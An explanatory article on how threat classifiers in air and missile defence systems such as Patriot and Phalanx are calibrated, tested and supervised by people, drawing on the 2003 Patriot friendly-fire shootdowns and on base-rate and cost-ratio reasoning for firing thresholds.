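# Reliability and Calibration of AI Threat Classifiers in Interception and Fire-Control Systems

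## How an interception system identifies a threat and where a person can step in

An interception system protects an area, a ship or a city by stopping airborne objects before they reach it. It has sensors (usually radar, often with infrared or ordinary cameras), computers that turn the sensor returns into a picture of the sky, and weapons such as missiles, guns, lasers or radio jammers. Fire control aims and releases the weapon. A threat classifier sits between the sensors and fire control. It is software that assigns each tracked object to a class such as hostile missile, drone or friendly aircraft, usually with a score. The classifier in Patriot, the US Army's first-line air and missile defence system since the 1980s, uses rules that engineers wrote. Developers of newer systems, especially those against drones, want to use models that learn from data.

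Armed forces automate threat identification because time is short. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry as a last line of defence, has a range of just under a mile and about six seconds to engage a target, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress et al., 2020). A person can examine very little in that time. Software that fires on its own classification is faster, but some of its errors will lead to shots. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often the classifier errs, whether it more often misses threats or flags harmless objects, and what checks come before the weapon fires.

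### From radar return to shot

The US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes how a single battery identifies and engages a target. The radar searches its sector and detects an object. Successive radar returns produce a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. The track goes to a truck-mounted control station, where the weapon control computer processes it and the object receives a label of unknown, friendly or hostile. If the label is hostile, the battery can engage the object. The computer sends a launch command to one launcher, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker takes over.

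Jones and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School traced one simulated engagement through a decision aid they designed, and their version has more checks. After the first detection, the aid requests more sensor data and confirms that the detection is valid. It then looks up which weapons are available and whether friendly forces are in the area before issuing the fire command. If the target survives, the aid can order another shot.

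Each step uses the previous step's output and often cannot check it. An object that the radar fails to detect never becomes a track, so later steps cannot correct the omission. The system can also create a track where there is no object. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot system for 35 years, traces one of its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 to such a false track. In his account, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, a launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy jet instead.

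Tracking errors are less visible. If the software merges two neighbouring objects into one track, the classifier may receive a speed and altitude that match neither object. Existing tools still handle closely spaced objects poorly, according to a Pentagon solicitation quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Errors can also arise when systems share tracks. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq and concluded that the communication links and the ability to match one sensor's tracks with another's were "simply not there". An aircraft that one crew has recognised as friendly may therefore appear to the next crew as an unknown.

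Identification determines whose object it is. The main electronic tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or ship sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because enemy aircraft, neutral aircraft and friendly ones with dead transponders all fail to answer. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out that a broken or accidentally inactive transponder could be enough to trigger a friendly-fire incident. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder; recognising enemy and neutral ones requires other techniques as well.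 The Defense Science Board judged that the older Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in Iraq, and training exercises had shown the same weakness before the war.

When the radio query doesn't identify an aircraft, crews can fall back on procedure. Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, describe this as comparing the aircraft's location, timing and flight plan with what a friendly aircraft should be doing. It helps crews recognize a friendly aircraft that hasn't replied if it is on its planned route, but does little if the aircraft has strayed.

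The next step, threat classification, identifies the type of object being tracked, and the label can determine whether the system is allowed to fire. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. It was therefore allowed to fire on an aircraft's track if that track was labeled as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that a series of earlier operational tests had indicated that Patriot's engagement logic misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it.

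The system uses the threat's classification to assign a weapon, so a classification error carries over into the assignment. The error can also cause an interceptor to launch in the wrong configuration. On the PAC-2, one of Patriot's interceptors, the software sets the fuze for either ballistic missiles or aircraft, depending on the mission selected. After launch, the only remedy is for the operator to abort the missile in flight, if anyone notices the error in the seconds remaining.

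### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot has two engagement modes. Semi-automatic mode requires human review, so the system will not fire until an operator authorises the individual shot. In automatic mode the operator only supervises, and the system fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator is slow, confused or looking at another screen, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode, even with the same radar picture and crew.

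Hawley regards Patriot's automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. He attributes this to the origin of its algorithms, which a contractor's engineer told him came from Safeguard, a 1970s American anti-ballistic missile system designed to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Practice changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, a process that Hawley himself considers too complex and fast for direct human involvement.

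In another arrangement, people set limits beforehand, such as a sector, a range of speeds or a period of time, and the system fires at whatever falls within them. Phalanx works roughly this way. Its radar detects fast-approaching objects and its gun fires without human approval, as Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* explains. Jones and colleagues see a place for the same arrangement as a last resort on a ship under attack by several missiles, where a decision aid might fire once the engagement has passed certain predefined gates without operator involvement. People exercise judgement only when setting the limits, before they know which objects will fall within them.

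Actual installations mix these arrangements. Patriot has a separate setting for identification, automatic or manual, so a crew may approve every shot while software alone has decided which tracks are hostile. Commanders can also require human approval at a different point in the sequence. At one point in 2003, they left Patriot in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so an order to bring a launcher back to "ready" amounted to permission to fire. The arrangement can also change with the pressure of an attack. In the simulations by Jones and colleagues, people decide under low stress, software assists them under moderate stress, and software decides alone under high stress.

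The mode switch does not show how much control a crew has. In Hawley's experience, an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### Programmed rules and learned classifiers

A programmed rule compares measured quantities with fixed limits. In a simplified example, the software labels a track a ballistic missile if it is faster than a certain speed, follows a ballistic path and returns no IFF reply. An engineer with access to the code can find out why a track received its label, and the same inputs will produce the same label each time. But programmed rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

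A learned classifier is trained on examples instead of being given written limits. Developers usually collect a large number of recorded or simulated tracks and label each with its correct class. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. For each new track, the model produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant to estimate the probability that the object is hostile. This estimate can be well off, so a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance. Such a model can combine many weak clues, including patterns in a radar return that engineers could not easily put into a rule. But Jones and colleagues note that gaps in the training data become biases in the model, and that the finished product often holds no account of how it reached a determination.

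Patriot's history is relevant to these models because most of what surrounds the classifier stays as it was. A false track or a silent transponder supplies the same bad evidence to a neural network as to a rule, and operators are under the same pressure of time. Brittleness has a close relative, too, in distribution shift: a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a classifier and those in which a crew uses it. Nor is it a new idea that cleverer software will cure misclassification. Hawley's 2007 report records that Patriot's developers had kept pursuing technical remedies, more artificial intelligence among them, while the system and its crew together remained insufficiently reliable at classifying and identifying tracks. (The report does not specify the techniques, which need not have resembled today's learned models.)

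None of this gives an error rate for a learned classifier. A good one might separate aircraft from missiles far better than Patriot's software did in 2003, but it might also fail on a track that any engineer would consider routine, for a reason nobody can find by reading the code. With rules, testers can at least start from the cases the programmers considered and look for ones they missed. A learned model may be weak wherever its training data were thin, and retraining can move those weak spots, so a test result for one version does not automatically hold for the next. Hawley says that human factors research, his own discipline, predicts the kinds of error very well but their timing and number very weakly. Similarly, Patriot's record can help testers decide which errors to look for in a learned classifier, but it is a poor guide to how often those errors will occur.

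### Four outcomes and one threshold

For rules and learned models alike, every track that the software classifies ends in one of four cells.

| | Software classifies it as a threat | Software classifies it as a non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is a threat** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **Object is not a threat** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The false alarm rate is the share of non-threats that the software classifies as threats. The miss rate in this table is the share of detected threats that it classifies as something else. It excludes threats that the radar missed, so a system can let many threats through even if its classifier has an excellent miss rate. A false alarm can lead to a false engagement, which is a shot at something that was not a threat. In semi-automatic mode this happens only if a person approves the shot, while in automatic mode it happens unless somebody intervenes.

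A learned classifier's score turns into a decision by means of a firing threshold. Let *s* be the score of a track and *t* the threshold, and let the software treat the track as a target whenever *s* ≥ *t*. Then:

- false alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | the object is not a threat)
- miss rate = P(*s* < *t* | the object is a threat)

When the threshold *t* goes up, fewer tracks of either kind reach it, so the false alarm rate falls or stays the same and the miss rate rises or stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a test set contains 100 threats and 100 non-threats. At a threshold of 0.5, the software misses 4 threats and raises 10 false alarms. At 0.9, it misses 15 and raises 1. The classifier is no better at the second setting, because both results come from the same 200 scores. To lower both rates at once, the designers need scores that separate threats from non-threats more cleanly.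 That takes a better model, better sensors or a longer look at the object, though a longer look uses up time that automation was meant to save.

Programmed rules involve the same trade-off. If an engineer lowers the speed above which a rule labels a track a missile, the rule will catch slower missiles but also mislabel more aircraft as missiles.

A designer can also set two thresholds and send the tracks that score between them to a person. This scheme, like any threshold interpreted as a probability, needs calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated when they match how often tracks turn out to be hostile, so that about 90 per cent of tracks with a score of 0.9 are hostile.

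### What forces use now and what they want

Some weapons have long been able to fire without a person approving each shot, including Patriot in its automatic mode and Phalanx. Neither provides evidence about learned classifiers, because Patriot follows programmed rules and Defense One's account of Phalanx mentions only radar detection of fast incoming objects. The same outlet reported in 2025 that the US Marine Corps had begun to use its Marine Air Defense Integrated System in training. This vehicle-mounted system combines radar and cameras with jamming equipment, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun, and it tracks threats much faster than a person can. In March 2025, the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give the system more autonomy. The contract shows what the Marines intend to field, but it provides little evidence of how well the present system distinguishes drones from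 other objects.

Elsewhere in drone defence, people still did much of the work in 2025. Grigoraș and Mușat wrote that even the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control, which they consider one of the most advanced systems, relied on manual processes. In the manual systems they describe, operators examine each radar track and activate the weapons one by one. Both authors teach or write from the perspective of a Romanian military academy. They argue for more automation and support the point with description rather than measurements.

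Colonel John Peterson, director of the US Army's counter-drone school, gave a similar account in *Army C-UAS University Accelerates AI For Drone CounterMeasure Defenses* (Osborn, 2025). He described current practice as "swivel chair operations" between multiple systems, and AI as a "decision aid" that would identify threats and give the commander or operator more time to decide.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, went further in August 2025. He told a symposium in Alabama that he wanted a system to discriminate a threat accurately, identify it positively and then select the right interceptor or non-kinetic weapon (such as a jammer) automatically. That covers most of the sequence from track to weapon assignment. He described this as "where we would definitely like to go" and did not claim that any unit had such a system. According to Defense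 One, he also considered additional sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomous weapons alone.

Statements from 2026 describe the software in more detail but are no firmer about how well it performs. In September the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool that combines video, radar, satellite and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts". The tool should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts are meant for analysts, human supervisors or fully automated workflows, so the same score might inform a person in one setting and trigger an automated action in another. Military Times also lists industrial partnerships, such as Northrop Grumman's with the AI firm Camgian, but gives no error rates for their products.

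Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, argued for a progression in which people begin inside the decision loop and end up outside it, as reported by Barrett (2026) in *‘It’s not science fiction’*. He made the case in terms of trust, but he also has a commercial interest in it.

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, would make the human role depend on the situation. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, expect a large attack to leave no time for a human decision on each shot. On Guetlein's plan, the software would take over more of the decisions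 just as the number of objects in the sky rose, and peacetime operation, with a person approving every shot, could hardly have tested it in those conditions. In April the programme had an initial architecture blueprint and had awarded contracts for key components, as *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) reported.

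## Setting the acceptable error rates from costs and base rates

Moving the firing threshold reduces either false alarms or misses and increases the other. The acceptable balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats regardless of the sensor evidence. The same calculation applies whether programmed rules, a learned model or a person identifies the object.

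### A firing rule from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that a tracked object is hostile, given all the evidence so far. Let *F* be the cost of a false engagement and *M* the cost of a miss, which here means holding fire on a real threat that the system has already tracked. For simplicity, this first version assumes that an interceptor always destroys its target, that correct decisions cost nothing and that there is no time for another look.

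Firing does harm only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire does harm only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is *pM*. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either of them in money.

| Cost of a false engagement | Fire only if *p* exceeds |
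|---|---|
| Equal to a miss | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Ten times a miss | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| A tenth of a miss | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

The last row allows a shot at an object that is probably harmless, because a miss is so much worse than a false engagement. Suppose there are eleven tracks, one of them is a threat, and nobody can tell which. Shooting at all eleven results in ten false engagements, and holding fire results in one miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false engagement, the two policies are equally bad, and any further evidence that a track is hostile makes firing at it the better choice.

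If an interceptor stops a real threat only with probability *k*, a shot prevents less harm and the rule becomes *p* > *F* / (*F* + *kM*). If *F* = *M* and *k* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. *F* should include the wasted interceptor and allow for the chance that the shot misses the harmless object. If a few more seconds would settle the identification and the object is still far enough away, waiting is better than deciding immediately.

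A designer can set a classifier's firing threshold to *F* / (*F* + *M*) only if its scores are calibrated.

### Who decides what an error costs

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives rough estimates of the deaths from each kind of error. Failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while launching at a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten. If a miss kills 1,000 people and a false engagement kills 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, so a battery should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a missile.

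Bertuccelli gave no derivation for his figures, and they suit only some threats. A ballistic missile with a chemical warhead, which coalition planners feared in Iraq, could kill a great many people. An anti-radiation missile mainly endangers the few soldiers around the battery's radar. The harm from missing one is therefore much closer to the harm from mistakenly shooting down a two-seat aircraft, which moves the threshold nearer to 0.5. A single ratio between these harms would be wrong for most kinds of threat.

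The outcome of one incident is also a poor guide to the cost of an error. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). A lower firing threshold could not have helped, because radar never detected the drone, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The next morning, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the loss to air defences in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Suspicion later fell on a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected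 of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in which case the mistake was probably a pilot's. The false engagements killed fewer people than the miss did, but the F-15 crews could easily have died, so *F* and *M* have to be averages over the possible outcomes.

Several groups influenced Patriot's ratio without stating one. Engineers wrote the classification criteria, commanders wrote the rules of engagement, and instructors taught crews how quickly to shoot. Patriot also inherited Safeguard's automatic logic, and Hawley points out that tolerance of risk is very high in a nuclear war. In terms of the firing rule, Safeguard's designers could treat *F* as very small compared with *M*.

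The ratio can also shift in the other direction within days. After the second shootdown of 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific authorisation, and a ballistic missile often leaves no time to get it. Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, and he adds that, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

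Any threshold *t* on a calibrated score implies a ratio between the harm of a false engagement (*F*) and the harm of a miss (*M*), because *F*/*M* = *t* / (1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. A critic can object that there is no agreed way to weigh a pilot's life against the lives of the people under a missile's path, and that writing a ratio into software turns a moral judgement into a configuration setting. But a force that refuses to discuss the ratio still sets one by using a threshold, and may have left the choice to a software engineer.

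This reply doesn't show that any particular ratio is right, and it won't persuade someone who refuses to add up expected harm and holds that a crew must never fire without near certainty. But that person still has to say what probability counts as near certain, and others can then weigh that figure against the losses it would allow. Anyone assessing a system can usefully require that a commander with the authority to make this choice has made it in writing for each class of threat.

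### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of these choices going wrong, though it involved programmed rules and human decisions rather than learned models. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and four allied nations deployed another 22 to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft, killing three crew members.

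One was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's display showed one heading straight for the crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen.

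The British board found the classification criteria much too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria can catch an unexpected type of missile, but they also misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

IFF should have prevented the shot. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. Ground staff had checked its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have stopped the engagement. (A transponder without power would presumably have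 been silent in Mode 1 too, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.)

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Tornado followed the published procedures for the speed and height of returning aircraft, but those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly.

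On 2 April, Patriot interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The battery had fired at what the system presented as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that two PAC-3 missiles hit White's aircraft, whereas an older PAC-2 had hit the Tornado. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar had also targeted an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery without injuring anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times.

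The Defense Science Board considered the missile defence a substantial success but found serious faults in how Patriot had operated: poor IFF, weak links between units and an operating philosophy that did not fit the war. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought such a design necessary against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to 1. The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and letting operators control more of the system's major actions.

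*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a similar view of IFF from an Army briefing. The Army's lessons-learned centre found that electronic identification had "low reliability" and urged crews to use procedural methods. But as the Tornado's route shows, procedures protect an aircraft only if the people who write them know where the batteries are.

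### Who fired, and in which mode

Sources disagree about how much the software contributed to the shootdowns. In April 2003 Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, expected investigators to examine the automatic mode as a possible cause. Bertuccelli wrote in slides a year later that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in that mode. For the Tornado this is probably wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that the battery was in a mode that required human approval and that the operator accepted the wrong classification and authorised the shot. The British summary also states that the crew launched the missile. It became public on 14 May 2004, the day after the date on Bertuccelli's slides, so he is very unlikely to have used it. The Defense Science Board called the protocol largely automatic, but it was describing Patriot operations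 in general.

Sources disagree on how much time that crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. In ten seconds a crew can do little except accept or reject the label on the screen, but with a minute they might have waited, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

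The two governments also stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on a failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired within existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its operation. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for setting error rates, because transponders will sometimes fail and a classifier's acceptable false alarm rate has to cover friendly aircraft that do not reply.

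Accounts differ on what Patriot misidentified when it shot down the F/A-18. In Hawley's account, the track was false, and a battery in automatic mode fired after an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. According to Central Command, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. They grew more confident as they received one another's reports, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

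Scharre's account largely agrees with Hawley's, but he relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so it is not independent confirmation. He also says it is unknown why the interceptor went for the jet. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, offered MIT Technology Review an outsider's hypothesis that neighbouring radars had interfered with one another and that the interceptors' homing was also faulty. Hawley's account carries weight because his team had read documents from the official inquiries, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

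The sources also disagree on who was at fault. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement, which Hawley considers unfair. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the case warranted no disciplinary action. Both accounts can be true, since the board only recommended a reprimand.

### Nine threats among 41,000 flights

The figures from Iraq show how much the base rate affects the chance that an alarm signals a real threat. We count each coalition sortie as one harmless object and each of the nine missiles as one threat, and we assume that the system misses none of the missiles.

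| False alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 82 | 9 of 91, or 10 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 of about 13, or 69 per cent |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 of 11, or 82 per cent |

A classifier with the first of these rates would correctly classify 99.8 per cent of friendly flights and all of the missiles. Nine out of ten of its alarms would still be false, because friendly flights far outnumber missiles.

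The share of alarms that are real is the average value of *p* for an alarm, so it can be used directly in the firing rule. With nine threats and 41,000 sorties, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the false alarm rate is below (*M*/*F*) × 9/41,000. If a false engagement and a miss are equally bad, the limit is about 1 in 4,600. If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss, the limit is about 1 in 46,000, or less than one false alarm in the whole war. If it is a tenth as bad, the limit is about 1 in 460.

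The last row of the table uses the two actual shootdowns as if they were the only false alarms. Two in 41,000 is about 1 in 20,500, but the same two events were also 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Hawley's 2007 report also counts 11 engagements by US units (nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft) and calls the 18 per cent rate unacceptable.

Whether the firing rule supports that verdict depends on how much worse a false engagement is than a missed missile. The system engaged nine real missiles (82 per cent of engagements) and two aircraft, so shooting was the better policy if a false engagement was less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile, and the worse policy if it was more. Anyone who would rather have had no Patriot at all than the Patriot of 2003 must put the ratio above 4.5. Most people who called the rate unacceptable probably meant only that better identification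 would have saved the aircraft without letting any missiles through.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on the expected mix of objects, so a commander needs to reconsider it when the mix changes, even if the software stays the same. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas while the coalition flew the same number of sorties, 92 per cent of alarms would have been real even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 500. Patriot's automatic protocol would have looked much more sensible against such an attack.

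### Per sortie, per track or per shot

Sorties are a convenient denominator because they were counted, but a single sortie could give Patriot many opportunities to err, or none. An aircraft might cross the coverage of several batteries, each of which could classify it repeatedly, or it might never come near one. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of the roughly 60 units had seen each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. Scharre concludes that a very small chance of failure becomes a near certainty with enough exposure. However, the Board's estimate is not a count of what the radars actually tracked.

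The sortie count also leaves out some harmless causes of alarms, such as false tracks. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, a false track started that engagement. The risk also varied between flights. A descending aircraft with a dead transponder, heading towards a battery, was in far more danger than one whose replies were getting through, and an average over 41,000 flights doesn't show this difference.

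The count of errors is also incomplete. It includes only the two false engagements that ended in shootdowns, and there were certainly more false alarms. A CBS account reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a reporter's time with a Patriot battery whose screens showed spurious targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. The 18 per cent excludes such alarms when crews held their fire. In any case, two events are too few to estimate the rate very precisely.

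The assumption of no misses holds only for the missiles that Patriot was supposed to stop. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that, according to Central Command, Patriot did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. The Arms Control Association, which publishes the magazine, later counted 14 that Patriot had not engaged. Four were reportedly out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and there was no official explanation for the other nine. Patriot also shot down no Iraqi cruise missiles, which fly low and can resemble aircraft on radar. Not all of these count as misses, since holding fire on a missile that will land in empty desert is the right decision, but the calculation has zero misses only because it leaves them all out.

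Base rates can also differ between classes within one war. Patriot fired at ten tracks it had labelled ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. It fired at one track labelled an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. One case proves little, but the combined figure of 82 per cent is no guide to the reliability of the anti-radiation label, which was wrong the only time a crew acted on it. A requirement for a future system should set a separate error limit for each class and state whether the limit applies per track, per flight or per engagement.

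A learned classifier can overstate the probability that an object is a threat if threats were more common in its training data than they are in the field. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of threats and non-threats, and a score of 0.9 is accurate for that mixture. A threat is then nine times as likely as a non-threat to produce that score. In a sky with nine threats for every 41,000 harmless objects, the odds that a track with that score is hostile are 9 × 9/41,000, or a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A battery that fired at 0.9 would hit almost only aircraft, even if the model distinguished missiles from aircraft as well as it did in the laboratory.

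## Measuring false alarms and misses

A limit such as one false alarm in 4,600 harmless flights is useful only if a test can show whether the classifier meets it. Testers must first decide what counts as one opportunity to err. They then need enough opportunities, of the right kind, to see errors that may occur once in tens of thousands of cases. Both tasks are the same for programmed rules and learned models.

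### Errors per look, track, hour and engagement

A radar look is a single measurement of an object, and a track joins many looks at the same object. In an invented example, testers run a system for ten hours while 200 harmless aircraft fly past. The radar looks at each aircraft 300 times, for a total of 60,000 looks. On 12 of those looks, spread across four aircraft, the software wrongly labels the aircraft a threat. One of the four keeps the label long enough for the system to fire at it. The system also correctly fires at four real threats.

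| Unit | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per look | 12 of 60,000 looks | 1 in 5,000 |
| Per track | 4 of 200 harmless aircraft | 1 in 50 |
| Per hour | 4 aircraft in 10 hours | 0.4 an hour |
| Per engagement | 1 of 5 engagements | 1 in 5 |

All four rates are correct, although the rate per engagement is a thousand times the rate per look. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the errors cluster. Here, errors on 1 in 5,000 looks affect only four of the 200 aircraft, because an aircraft that resembles a missile on one look tends to resemble one on the next. If errors on separate looks were independent, they would affect about 12 aircraft.

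The hourly false-alarm rate rises and falls with traffic, so a test in quiet airspace makes the system look better than it would in busy airspace. The hourly rate is still a good measure of how often a crew has to deal with a false alarm. The firing rule applies to one object at a time, so the false-alarm rate per track is the natural one to compare with a limit derived from base rates and the harm each kind of error causes.

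The term "false alarm rate" has more than one meaning. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which sets out a way to test commercial counter-drone systems, divides false alarms by all alarms. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by sound, defines it as the probability of an alarm when no drone is present. In the earlier Iraq example with 82 false alarms, the rate is 90 per cent under the first definition and 0.2 per cent under the second.

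The 2024 test method also counts errors by duration, so a wrong label that lasts five seconds counts the same at long range as just before a shot. The testers did not have the flight paths of the birds in the area, so they could not be sure whether a track labelled "bird" was a bird or noise. Without a count of the harmless objects, they could not reliably calculate what share of those objects raised an alarm.

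Software can also lower its error rate per track by waiting for more observations. Akyon, Akagunduz and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification*, trained models on sequences of images to reduce the number of false drone tracks. Using sequences raised scores for classifying birds by up to 73 per cent. An error rate for single images would therefore be a poor measure of such a system's performance, and a rate per track is meaningful only if the testers state how long the software had to decide.

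### Misses in detection and misses in classification

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) lists detection, tracking and classification as separate steps in defending against drones. The system must complete all three before it can fire at a threat, so the share of threats it can fire at is the product of the three success rates. Suppose a radar detects 90 per cent of drones, the software tracks 95 per cent of those, and the classifier correctly labels 98 per cent of the tracked drones. The system then misses about 16 per cent of the drones, even though the classifier's own miss rate is 2 per cent.

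A civilian system shows how large the gap can be between a classifier's accuracy and the share of objects the detector finds. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that detect birds of prey near wind turbines so that a turbine can shut down in time. Two detection methods found 59.3 and 62.4 per cent of the birds, while the learned classifier had an accuracy of 98.2 per cent on its own test images. On single images, even a perfect classifier could not have recognised more birds than the detector found. The system also tracks objects across images, so it may detect a bird that it missed in an earlier one, and the share of birds it never detects could be much lower than the share it misses in a single image.

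The classifier produced 1.1 per cent false positives and 0.7 per cent false negatives. These figures and the 98.2 per cent accuracy add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the test images. If so, calculating the false alarm rate among non-birds requires knowing how many non-birds the test contained. Adding pictures of paragliders, which were common because of a nearby airfield, raised the false positives significantly.

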